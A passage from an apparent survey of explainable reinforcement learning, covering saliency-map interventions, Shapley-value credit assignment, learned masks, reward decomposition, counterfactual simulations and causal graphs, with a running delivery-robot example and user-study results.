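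Atrey and colleagues suggest stating each claim in a falsifiable form: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise something, which results in a certain behaviour. The next step is to change the object and see what happens. They used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the game's state directly. Moving a wall of bricks this way produces a valid game screen, whereas blurring a patch produces an image the game would never show. They trained agents on two games and tested three claims with gradient, blur and object-based saliency maps.

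The first claim came from Breakout, where players hit a ball at a wall of bricks. Strong agents often knock a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel lights up on the saliency map, which suggests that they aim for it. If they do, the tunnel should light up wherever it is. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Shifting the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern, so the brightness seemed to depend on the tunnel's position.

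The second claim was that an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, might be using the displayed score as a guide to which path to follow, because the score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the score to zero every few steps, changing it at random, fixing it for the whole game, and making it count down from 3,000. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, typically because it died earlier, but the score stayed about as salient as before. In the object-based maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but they gave little indication of which changes would harm its performance.

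The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies looked brighter on the saliency maps when they were close. The object-based maps showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames. With the blur method, closer enemies were slightly more salient during ordinary play, with correlations of about −0.2 to −0.3. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship mostly disappeared.

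These experiments covered only two games and one type of agent. In the Breakout and enemy tests, the researchers measured whether the map changed, not whether the agent played differently. An agent might still aim at a tunnel that its map no longer highlights. The results therefore cast more doubt on the maps as proof that an agent aims at tunnels than on the idea that it does.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are for exploration, and that explanations drawn from them need other support. Researchers can use a map to form a hypothesis, then test it with an intervention. Suppose a map of the delivery robot's camera image highlights the people in the corridor. The robot may be avoiding people, or it may be avoiding anything that hides the floor. If it also goes to the hall when it sees a stack of boxes instead of people, the map highlighted the right region, but "it avoids people"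 was the wrong explanation. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers have continued to use the maps mainly for exploration.

### Dividing the credit among features

Testing one feature at a time fails when two features carry the same information, as with the robot's two cameras. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by considering every combination of features. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote together but none can alone, so each gets a third of the credit despite their different sizes.

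For an agent, the features take the place of the parties. Let $v(C)$ be the result when the agent can observe only the features in set $C$, and let $n$ be the number of features. The credit for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the difference that feature $i$ makes when the agent already has the features in $C$. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. It is the only way of dividing credit that satisfies four conditions:

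- The credits add up to the total change.
- Features that always make the same difference get the same credit.
- A feature that never makes a difference gets none.
- If one combines two games, the credits combine in the same way.

The formula needs to know what the agent would do with some features hidden, which its policy doesn't specify. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, answer this by averaging the policy over the states that are compatible with what the agent can still see:

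$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\, \pi(a \mid s')$$

Here $s_C$ stands for the visible features of state $s$, and $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is how often the agent is in state $s'$ when it sees those features. To explain performance, the SVERL framework has the agent follow this averaged policy and uses the expected return as $v(C)$. The local version hides features only in the state being explained, and the global version hides them in every state.

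Suppose the delivery robot finds the corridor crowded half the time and can also see whether the parcel is red or blue, which is unrelated to the crowding. If crowding is hidden, the averaged policy takes each route half the time. It averages $(1 + 12)/2 = 6.5$ when the corridor is crowded and $(13.5 + 12)/2 = 12.75$ when it is empty, or 9.625 overall. If crowding is visible, the robot gets 12 when the corridor is crowded and 13.5 when it is empty, or 12.75 overall.

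| Visible features | Mean return |
|---|---|
| None | 9.625 |
| Colour | 9.625 |
| Crowding | 12.75 |
| Crowding and colour | 12.75 |

With two features, there are two orders in which to reveal them. Crowding adds 3.125 whether it comes first or second, and colour adds nothing:

$$\phi_{\text{crowding}} = \tfrac12(12.75 - 9.625) + \tfrac12(12.75 - 9.625) = 3.125, \qquad \phi_{\text{colour}} = 0$$

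The credit of 3.125 depends on how the robot is assumed to act when it can't see the crowd. A robot that could make a new plan would always take the hall and average 12, so seeing the crowd would be worth only 0.75 to it. Beechey and colleagues don't retrain the agent for each set of features, because the new policy would be solving a different problem and may not act like the original agent. They instead average the original policy's action probabilities, which gives the policy closest to them in squared error. The credit therefore measures how much the original policy relies on seeing the crowd.

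### Action, prediction and performance

Some earlier work explained agents by applying Shapley values to their value estimates. Beechey and colleagues object that this shows how a feature affects the agent's prediction of its return, which is a different question from how it affects the chosen action or the return the agent actually gets. The table gives the local credit for crowding in each of the three cases.

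| State of the corridor | Probability of chosen action | Predicted return | Actual expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | +0.5 | −0.75 | +5.5 |
| Empty | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.75 |

Seeing a crowd lowers the predicted return from the average of 12.75 to 12, so its credit is −0.75. But seeing the crowd also stops the robot from taking the corridor half the time, which improves its actual return by 5.5. The negative credit therefore doesn't mean that the robot would perform better without looking.

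A feature can also affect the action without affecting performance. Suppose a car reaches a junction where both turnings lead to equally short routes, and it turns left only if it sees a road sign. The sign explains the turn but makes no difference to the length of the journey. In noughts and crosses, a feature can affect performance without affecting the value estimate. An agent that always draws against a perfect opponent predicts the same result from every position, so every square gets zero credit for the prediction. But the agent might lose if it couldn't see the two marks it has to block, so those squares do get credit for performance.

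Seeing more can make an agent do worse. In a task where a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination, knowing the destination lowered the agent's performance before the pick-up. If the agent could see the destination but not the passenger, it was more likely to set off in the wrong direction.

Saliency maps also show the difference between an action and a prediction. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) used gradients to compare two network designs at different image resolutions. The maps for the value estimate covered large parts of the scene at every resolution. With one of the designs, the maps for the policy became more concentrated as the resolution rose.

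### Correlated features and the cost of an exact answer

Averaging over compatible states can give credit to a feature that the policy never uses. Suppose the parcels are red whenever the corridor is crowded and blue whenever it is empty. The colour then reveals whether the corridor is crowded, so the averaged policy does as well with colour alone as with crowding alone. Each feature therefore gets 1.5625 of the credit, even though the robot's rule uses only crowding.

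Filling in the hidden features independently of the visible ones avoids this, so colour gets no credit. But the average then includes situations that never occur, such as a blue parcel in a crowd, where the policy's output may mean little. Beechey and colleagues mainly use compatible states, though their framework allows both. Filling in features independently is better for a developer who wants to know which sensor the program reads, while using compatible states is better for finding out which observations carry the information that the agent acts on.

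Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because $n$ features form $2^n$ sets and each set may require an average over all the states. A small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states has 256 sets. A version with 36 features has about 69 billion sets and at least 280 billion states.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, use neural networks to estimate the values instead. For explanations of performance, their method, FastSVERL, trains three:

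1. The first receives states with some features hidden and tries to predict the agent's action probabilities. Because it can't tell apart states that look the same, it learns their average, which is $\pi_C$.
2. The second estimates the return if the agent acts on this average in the state being explained and on its usual policy elsewhere.
3. The third learns to output the Shapley values for any state. Its training rewards it for credits that add up to the right change for each set of features.

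On the small Mastermind game, where exact values are available, the mean squared error of all three networks fell below 0.01. This means a typical error of less than 0.1, which could still matter for a feature with little credit. Errors also build up from one network to the next, as the later networks were less accurate when they learned from the earlier networks' estimates than when they had exact values.

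Beechey and Şimşek also trained networks to explain actions in three much larger versions of the game. The networks stopped improving after about 0.7 to 1.3 million updates each, with no clear increase as the games got larger. But nobody can compute the exact values for these games, so the results don't show how accurate the networks are. A low error for the network that outputs the credits means only that its outputs are close to the estimates it learned from, which may be wrong. In one example the credits looked sensible, with most going to recent guesses and none to the unused rows of the board.

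### Learned masks and their scores

For agents that see images, some newer methods train a network to produce the map directly. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, developed one called VisionMask. It draws a mask for each possible action, marking the pixels that favour that action. During training, the agent receives images in which only the masked pixels are visible and a fill colour covers the rest. VisionMask learns to draw masks that meet these conditions:

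- The mask for the chosen action makes the agent choose that action.
- The masks for other actions don't.
- The pixels outside a mask leave the agent with no preference.
- The masks are small.

There is no correct map to compare these masks with, so researchers commonly use deletion and insertion scores. A deletion test removes pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracks the probability of the agent's original action. An insertion test starts with a blank or distorted image and adds the pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting probability curve. A good map should have a low deletion score, because the action quickly becomes less likely, and a high insertion score.

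The table compares VisionMask with SARFA and with RISE, a method from image classification that covers the image with random masks and records their effect. Each cell gives the deletion score, then the insertion score, in per cent.

| Environment | SARFA | RISE | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 55.6 / 21.4 | 18.9 / 38.0 | 20.4 / 67.6 |
| Enduro | 33.3 / 33.4 | 37.6 / 39.1 | 32.9 / 41.2 |
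| Seaquest | 7.6 / 8.7 | 8.1 / 29.0 | 6.4 / 34.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 18.8 / 15.6 | 26.2 / 45.7 | 17.0 / 62.8 |
| VizDoom | 16.7 / 17.4 | 14.6 / 14.5 | 14.2 / 18.1 |
| Highway driving | 20.4 / 25.6 | 20.0 / 22.1 | 19.8 / 25.8 |

VisionMask has the best score in every case except deletion in Super Mario Bros. Its lead is large for insertion in three of the games but tiny in the driving task.

Part of this lead may come from VisionMask's training, which rewards masks that preserve the agent's action when the other pixels are removed. The insertion test measures something similar. *Learn to Rank* (2026), a method for image classifiers, trains on approximations of the deletion and insertion scores themselves. High scores after such training show that it worked, but the network may still have found pixels that trigger an action in a mostly blank image and matter less in normal play.

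The scores also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. When Zuo and colleagues tried different fills in Super Mario Bros, VisionMask's insertion score ranged from 51.7 with black to 67.5 with the game's background colour. Black gave the worst insertion score of the four fills but the best deletion score.

Huber and colleagues found that the fill could even reverse a result. They measured how quickly the advantage of the chosen action (its Q-value minus the value of the state) recovered as pixels returned to the screen. In Pac-Man, SARFA's maps scored 1.70 against 0.06 for random maps when the fill was black, but −0.74 against −0.22 when it was random noise. When the researchers also used noise to create SARFA's maps, the maps scored 1.12 on the noise test but did about as badly as random maps on the black test.

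No method did well on every version of the test. SARFA was generally best at finding what affected the choice of action, while simply covering patches of the screen worked better for the value of the state. Ranking maps therefore makes little sense without saying which of the two they are meant to explain. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out that the curves of different image classifiers aren't directly comparable unless their output probabilities are calibrated in the same way, and the same should apply to comparing scores between agents.

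The scores also don't test whether people interpret a saliency map correctly. In one Super Mario Bros frame, VisionMask highlighted a piranha plant, and removing the plant changed the agent's action from moving left to jumping right. This is good evidence that the plant mattered in this frame, but to find out whether the agent avoids piranha plants in general, one would have to put them in other places and watch what the agent does.

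## Why this action and not another: comparing consequences

A saliency map or a Shapley value can show that the robot reacted to the crowd, but not what was wrong with the corridor. People who ask "why not the corridor?" may want to know what would have had to change for the robot to take it, or why it was the worse choice. Answering the second question requires comparing the expected consequences of the two routes.

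Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, divide comparisons of actions' consequences into two groups. Some contrast objectives, describing what the agent expects to gain or lose from each action, and others contrast outcomes, describing what would happen after each one. The two can conflict if the agent misjudges its options. Among papers that explain actions by their expected outcomes, Saulières counts 16 that describe future states and 10 that describe future rewards.

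### One Q-value for each kind of reward

A reward is often a sum of parts, such as a cost for each step and a penalty for collisions. A standard agent receives only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts separate and learn a Q-value for each. If $C$ is the set of reward components, then

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

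The second equation follows from the first because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each $Q^\pi_c$ is the expected future total of one component, and all of them assume the same policy $\pi$. To explain why the agent prefers action $a$ to the foil $b$, one subtracts component by component:

$$\Delta_c(s,a,b) = Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,b)$$

These differences add up to the gap between the two Q-values. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the list a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart. For the delivery robot in front of a crowded corridor, it looks like this:

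| Component | Hall | Corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| Delivery | 20 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 | +6 |
| Collision | 0 | 0.3 × −30 = −9 | +9 |
| Total | 12 | 1 | +11 |

Lipton left open what to do when some differences favour the fact (the action taken) and others favour the foil (the alternative). The bars show the differences on both sides and how far apart the two sides are.

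But they follow the way the designer divided the reward, which may not match the causes. A collision reduces the robot's total reward through both the penalty and the lost delivery. The danger of the corridor therefore accounts for 15 points, but the bar labelled "collision" shows only 9.

### The shortest sufficient reason

Three bars are easy to read, but the reward for the video game Dota 2 had more than ten parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to a minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX. They first add up everything that counts against the chosen action:

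$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|$$

The positive part of the explanation, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than $d$. If several sets are equally small, MSX⁺ is the one with the largest sum. A program can find it by adding advantages from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds $d$.

For the robot, $d$ is 4, the penalty for the extra steps. Either the delivery advantage of 6 or the collision advantage of 9 would be enough by itself. The collision advantage is larger, so the explanation is that the robot took the hall because avoiding a collision outweighs the four extra steps.

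The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why every reason in MSX⁺ is necessary. Suppose an action has advantages of 6, 5 and 3 and disadvantages of 7 and 2. The disadvantages total 9, so MSX⁺ must contain the 6 and the 5. Without the 5, the disadvantage of 7 alone would outweigh the remaining 6. MSX⁻ therefore contains only the 7, and the user sees three numbers instead of five.

Khan and colleagues had used a similar idea for their course adviser, but they assumed that anything left out of the explanation took its worst possible value, which makes explanations longer. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the values the agent predicted, since its preference depends on those. The short version still leaves out the overall margin of 11.

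### Learning components that match the policy

Splitting the reward is simple, but learning the right Q-value for each part is harder. After each step, the learning algorithm moves $Q_c(s,a)$ towards $r_c + \gamma Q_c(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action it assumes will come next. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three choices of $a'$:

- In HRA, an earlier method for speeding up learning, each component assumes the next action that is best for itself.
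- In drSARSA, every component uses the action the agent takes next, including random actions it takes to explore.
- In drQ, every component uses the action with the highest total Q-value.

Suppose the robot is about to reach the fork and the corridor is crowded. HRA calculates the step component for the corridor, which gives −4, and the delivery and collision components for the hall, which gives 20 and 0. The sum, 16, is too high because no route is both as short as the corridor and as safe as the hall. drQ calculates all three components for the hall, which gives the correct sum, 12.

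Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ's components converge to the correct values for the optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The proof covers tables of values but not neural networks. But in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, neural networks learned almost exact components with drQ and drSARSA, while HRA's were far off.

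The components also explained why the HRA agent, in the cell just below the treasure, repeatedly walked into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would end the run. The gold component predicted that the agent could still collect gold after bumping into the wall, but the agent never went for it.

In the spacecraft game LunarLander, the reward components showed that the agent chose its actions mostly for shaping rewards, the extra rewards that designers add to speed up learning. Near the landing pad, the minimal explanation consisted of rewards for controlling speed and getting closer to the pad, although one would expect the agent to act mainly to avoid a crash.

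The researchers also found large positive Q-values for penalties, even though penalties can never add up to a positive number. They traced this to the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's weights, which produced small positive errors early in training. These errors grew as the network learned from its own estimates. This use of the method is convincing because the sign alone proves that the values are wrong, and a single overall Q-value could have hidden the error.

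These agents all choose actions by their Q-values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, extends the approach to actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a value estimate together. Here too, its main use is to help developers find out why learning has failed.

### Wrong estimates and missing names

Reward bars show the agent's estimates, which can be wrong. A robot that has never hit anyone might put the collision component at 0 and the delivery component at 20 for both routes. If someone asks why it drove into a crowd instead of using the hall, the bars will show only a saving of four steps. This accurately explains the robot's preference but is a bad forecast of the outcome. An operator who knows the building would notice that the collision bar is missing.

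Errors are most likely for the foil, because agents seldom take actions with low estimated values and so have little data about them. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that reducing exploration alone cannot fix drSARSA's values, since it leaves even less data about these actions.

Someone also has to name the components. In TalkToAgent, the question-answering system for water tanks, Kim and colleagues use a language model for this. It reads the program that computes the reward, identifies the meaningful parts and rewrites the program to return them separately. This works only if the reward is available as readable code.

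*Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) instead describes a way to learn how to split the reward, by looking for components that an agent can obtain without also obtaining the others. These components may not match the parts people would ask about. For instance, the robot's deliveries and collisions would be hard to separate this way, because a robot that pursues deliveries also avoids collisions.

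A related approach separates how much of each outcome the agent expects from how much that outcome matters. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) estimates the expected amounts of outcomes such as shot value and time with the ball near the opponent's goal, then multiplies each by a weight. Analysts can change the weights and see which actions would score highest.

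For the robot in front of an empty corridor, the expected amounts are 4 steps, 0.95 deliveries and 0.05 collisions. If the penalty for a collision were 90 instead of 30, the corridor would be worth $-4 + 19 - 4.5 = 10.5$, less than the hall's 12. The football paper warns that such results are only a sensitivity analysis, because the expected amounts still come from the old policy. For a robot with one decision to make, those amounts would stay the same, but a football team that valued shots more would also play the rest of the move differently, which would change them.

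### Simulating the alternative

People may find it easier to judge events than amounts of reward. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that simulates what would happen under the agent's policy and under the policy the user has in mind, then describes the difference in the user's terms.

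Their example is an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. A user might ask why it goes up and then right instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method answers in four steps:

1. It turns the question into a foil policy by adding a bonus to the actions the user asked about: $Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$. Here $Q_t$ is what the agent has learned and $Q_I$ is the bonus.
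2. It simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps, using a model of how actions change the state.
3. It translates the simulated states and actions into concepts such as "next to a trap" or "at the goal". Separate classifiers learn to recognise these.
4. It removes the consequences that both policies share and puts the rest into a sentence.

The bonus would have to be more than 11 to send the delivery robot into the crowded corridor. The bonus shrinks with distance from the starting state, so the agent gradually returns to its usual behaviour. The simulation therefore shows what this agent would do after the detour, which would be hidden if it were forced to follow the user's instructions exactly.

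Step 2 can go wrong when an action has several possible results, because van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most likely one at each step. The most likely result of entering the crowded corridor is a safe delivery, which happens 70 per cent of the time. The comparison would then be between deliveries in 4 and 8 steps, so the robot's choice of the hall would look like a mistake. Van der Waa and colleagues mention a full map of the possible states and their probabilities as an alternative, which would include the collision but take more work to compute and explain.

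In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for the grid world. They tended to prefer explanations of the whole strategy to those of a single action, and they also tended to prefer explanations with plenty of information. The researchers note that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple task. The survey measured people's preferences but did not test their understanding.

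Contrast does not always make an explanation easier to use. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) gave people decision trees describing how an agent moves through a maze. Some trees were complete. Others gave the agent's action only where it differed from that of "Alice", whose simple rule the participants had memorised, and otherwise contained the instruction to do the same as Alice.

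The complete trees generally worked better when they were the same size as the contrastive ones or smaller. When they were larger, there was no significant difference. Most answers were correct, so the comparison was mainly about speed. Of the 87 participants, 36 were excluded for failing the practice questions. The trees described what the agent does without giving reasons, so the result is weak evidence about "why not" answers. It does show that looking up a foil takes people effort, even one they know well.

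### Two courses on one screen

COViz, the method Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) present in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, shows the alternative as a video. It runs the agent in a simulator and pauses at every state. There it forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets it follow its own policy for a few steps (seven in the experiments), and then rewinds and continues the original run. In a driving game, the video shows the agent's car and a red rectangle where the car would have gone.

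To pick the clips worth showing, COViz compares how good the two end points are by the agent's own estimate:

$$\text{Im}(s_i) = \left|V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|$$

Here $s^{p}_{i+k}$ is the state $k$ steps after the chosen action and $s^{q}_{i+k}$ is the state $k$ steps after the alternative.

The researchers trained three drivers with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw four situations per driver and judged which of two goals, such as speed or changing lanes, it prioritized. Each person saw one type of explanation in the first study and all three types that explain single decisions in the second. The table shows the percentage of correct comparisons.

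| Explanation | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent alone | 31 | not tested |
| COViz | 42 | 40 |
| Reward bars | 45 | 48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 64 | 63 |

The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies, while COViz and the bars did not differ significantly from each other. It makes sense that the two complement each other, because the bars show what the driver expects to gain and the video shows what happens on the road. Anderson and colleagues had earlier found that reward bars helped non-experts significantly only when combined with saliency maps. Amitai and colleagues describe each explanation alone as better than random, but guessing would get half of two-way questions right, and only the combination did better than that.

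In the second study, however, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last. One called the combination "too confusing". In the first study, participants who saw only clips of the agent scored lowest and reported the highest average satisfaction, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

COViz changes only one action, which a driver can often undo immediately. When states were selected by the gap between Q-values, as in HIGHLIGHTS, the agent returned to its path so quickly that the two videos were almost identical. Chance is also a problem, because a video of one simulated run through the robot's crowded corridor would show only one outcome, which would be a safe delivery seven times out of ten.

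Kim and colleagues get around the first problem by letting users hold an alternative action for a period of time. Users can also ask for a different style of control, such as a more cautious one. The system then recalculates the agent's actions $a_t$ with a smoothing factor $\alpha$:

$$a^{new}_t = a^{new}_{t-1} + \alpha\,(a_t - a^{new}_{t-1})$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, each action moves only part of the way from the previous action to the agent's choice, so the pumps change speed more gradually. If $\alpha$ is above 1, each action overshoots that choice. A language model chooses $\alpha$ from the user's wording, so "cautious" always means "slow to change", though an operator might have meant keeping tank levels well below the brim.

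### Building the comparison into the agent

A simulation shows what would follow from each action, but the agent may have chosen for some other reason. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) raises this objection to van der Waa's method, whose explanations are not connected to the calculation behind the agent's preference. The paper proposes an agent that must use the quantities in the explanation to choose its actions.

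Their network first predicts how much of each named feature will follow an action, such as fuel use or time spent in some area. A second part, the combining function $\hat C$, turns the list of predictions $\hat Q_F(s,a)$ into a Q-value:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat C\big(\hat Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

Nothing else reaches the Q-value, so any preference must come from a difference in the predictions.

Suppose the robot predicts the number of steps $n$ and the chance of a collision $p$, and combines them as $20 - n - 50p$. The hall takes four more steps, which contributes −4. Its collision chance is lower by 0.3, which contributes $0.3 \times 50 = 15$. The total is still 11, but the collision risk now appears as a single bar of 15. Features can correspond to events, so a collision doesn't have to be split between two parts of the reward.

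When $\hat C$ is not a weighted sum, the effect of one prediction depends on the others. Lin and colleagues then move gradually from the predictions for the foil to those for the chosen action, and add up how much each feature changes the Q-value along the way. The contributions still add up exactly to the gap between the two actions' Q-values, and Lin and colleagues call an explanation with this property sound. They shorten long explanations with the same MSX method.

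A sound explanation accurately describes how the agent calculated its choice, but the predictions used in that calculation may still be wrong. The method also needs people to supply the features, and it can explain only agents built in this way. An operator with an ordinary trained network would have to train a new agent, which might act differently.

### From an action to a reward through a causal graph

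The comparisons so far leave out how an action brings about its consequences. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explains this with an action influence model, a graph of which variables affect which others when the agent takes a given action.

The main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. Supply depots and barracks affect the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. A person draws arrows to represent these effects. During training, the method learns an equation for each variable and each action that affects it. For example, one equation predicts army size from the number of depots and barracks, and applies only when the agent trains soldiers.

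To answer "why build a supply depot?", the method follows the arrows from the action to the reward. Building one means more depots, which lead to a larger army, which leads to more destroyed units and buildings. When the chain is long, the explanation includes only the first and last links.

To answer "why not build barracks?", the method compares the chain of consequences from building a depot with the chain from building barracks. In the example, the agent has 1 depot, 2 barracks and an army of 22. The method works out that barracks would have been the better choice if the agent had 3 depots and everything else were the same. The answer is therefore that the agent prefers to build a depot to have more depots, since its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

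Only half of this answer is contrastive. Building barracks also leads to a larger army and more destruction, so both actions serve the same goal, and citing it fails Lipton's difference condition. The number of depots does distinguish the two actions, but the answer omits the numbers 1 and 3. With them, a player could predict that the agent will switch to barracks once it has enough depots.

To check that the models fit their agents, Madumal and colleagues used the equations to predict each agent's next action. They picked the variable furthest from the value its equation predicted, and assumed the agent would take the action linked to it. With linear equations, these predictions were right 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft, but only 68.4 per cent in LunarLander and 56.9 per cent in BipedalWalker. The method was not designed for continuous actions like BipedalWalker's, but even in LunarLander,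 nearly a third of the agent's actions did not fit the model used to explain them.

### What people learned from the causal explanations

Madumal and colleagues ran a study with 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched five short clips of the StarCraft agent, and those in the explanation groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions about its actions. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned nothing, so the maximum was 16.

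| Explanation | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Causal chains | 10.90 |
| Causal chains with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only, based on Khan and colleagues | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The basic causal chains worked significantly better than either no explanation or relevant variables alone. The detailed version was not significantly better than either. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching the clips. Even the best group scored well below the maximum.

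The gain is good evidence that the chains helped people predict this agent. Part of the gain may come from learning how the game works, since participants rated their StarCraft experience at only about 2 out of 5 on average and the diagrams showed what depots and barracks are for. StarCraft was also the task where the model predicted the agent best, so the result may not hold for tasks where the chains fit less well.

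The explanations had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people might need more time with the agent, or that the agent wasn't a trustworthy player. In the second case, the lack of an effect would be a good sign, because explaining a weak player's actions should not make people trust it more.

### Learning the graph from play

Madumal and colleagues say that having to draw the graph by hand is a weakness of their approach. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, instead learn the arrows from recorded steps. They draw an arrow from one variable to another only if the first helps predict the second's next value when all the other variables are known. For the delivery robot, the time of day might predict collisions, but it would get no arrow to collisions if it added nothing once the crowd was known.

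The model can then trace a chain from any action, taken or not, to the rewards that interest the user. Yu and colleagues also train the agent partly on the model's predictions. This ties the explanation more closely to the agent than a graph fitted after training would, although the policy is still a separate network.

Testing for arrows in this way becomes slow as the number of variables grows. For each pair of variables, *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) trains a set of regression trees to predict how one changes, given the other and the remaining variables. It estimates the effect by comparing the predictions for a high and a low value of the possible cause, and draws an arrow if the middle 95 per cent of the estimates are all positive or all negative. A global graph combines all the recorded games, while a local one shows the strength of each effect in a particular situation.

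The table compares the local graphs with two simpler models on how well they predicted agents' actions. It also shows how long the global graph took to build, and the last column gives the time for the faster of two established methods.

| Task | Linear model (%) | Decision tree (%) | CausalXRL (%) | Time for CausalXRL (s) | Time for older method (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
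| LunarLander | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| PongDuel | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 0.5 | 7.4 |

CausalXRL is clearly faster, and more accurate on three of the four tasks. But the test included only situations where CausalXRL had found a cause for the action in its graph, so the figures don't measure how often it can explain an action at all.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the graphs on eight experienced players of strategy games. In MicroRTS, a simple game of this kind, the players answered all 8 questions correctly with a local graph. Without one, they had Shapley-based scores for each feature and could look back at earlier states, and they answered 4 of 8 correctly. The researchers call this evidence exploratory. One question was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units. The graph displays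 something close to the answer, so players may have read it off without understanding the agent any better.

Some of the arrows can be checked against the rules of MicroRTS. Only barracks can produce Heavy units, so there should be an arrow from enemy barracks to enemy Heavy units. In a test of different thresholds, this arrow appeared at 90 per cent but not at 95 per cent, the method's normal setting. At 99 per cent, the arrows between the agent's own Heavy and Ranged units disappeared too, although the paper's main example of a strategy is a trade-off between those two.

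An arrow may also link two variables when neither causes the other. The method assumes that the list of variables, which experts choose, includes everything relevant. Zhang and colleagues added elapsed game time because otherwise variables that merely change at the same stage of play could look like cause and effect.

Even a correct graph describes how the game unfolds when the agent plays, which depends on the rules and the opponent's habits as well as the agent's choices. Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs represent the agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning. For the delivery robot, a graph might correctly show that crowds cause collisions and collisions prevent deliveries, even if crowds always come at the same hour and the robot's network relies on the time of day instead of detecting them. Reward bars wouldn't reveal this either, since the robot could be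 using the time to estimate the collision component.

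## What would have led the agent to act differently

The other way to answer "why not the corridor?" is to say what would have had to change for the agent to take it. This counterfactual can be a changed state, history or policy.

| What changes | Question about the robot | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| State | When would it have taken the corridor at 9:15? | If the chance of a collision had been below 8 per cent |
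| History | After a crash in the corridor, which earlier action would have prevented it? | Turning into the hall at the fork |
| Policy | How little would a robot that always takes the corridor have to change to average a return of 12? | It would have to take the hall on about 45 per cent of crowded trips |

### The nearest state with a different action

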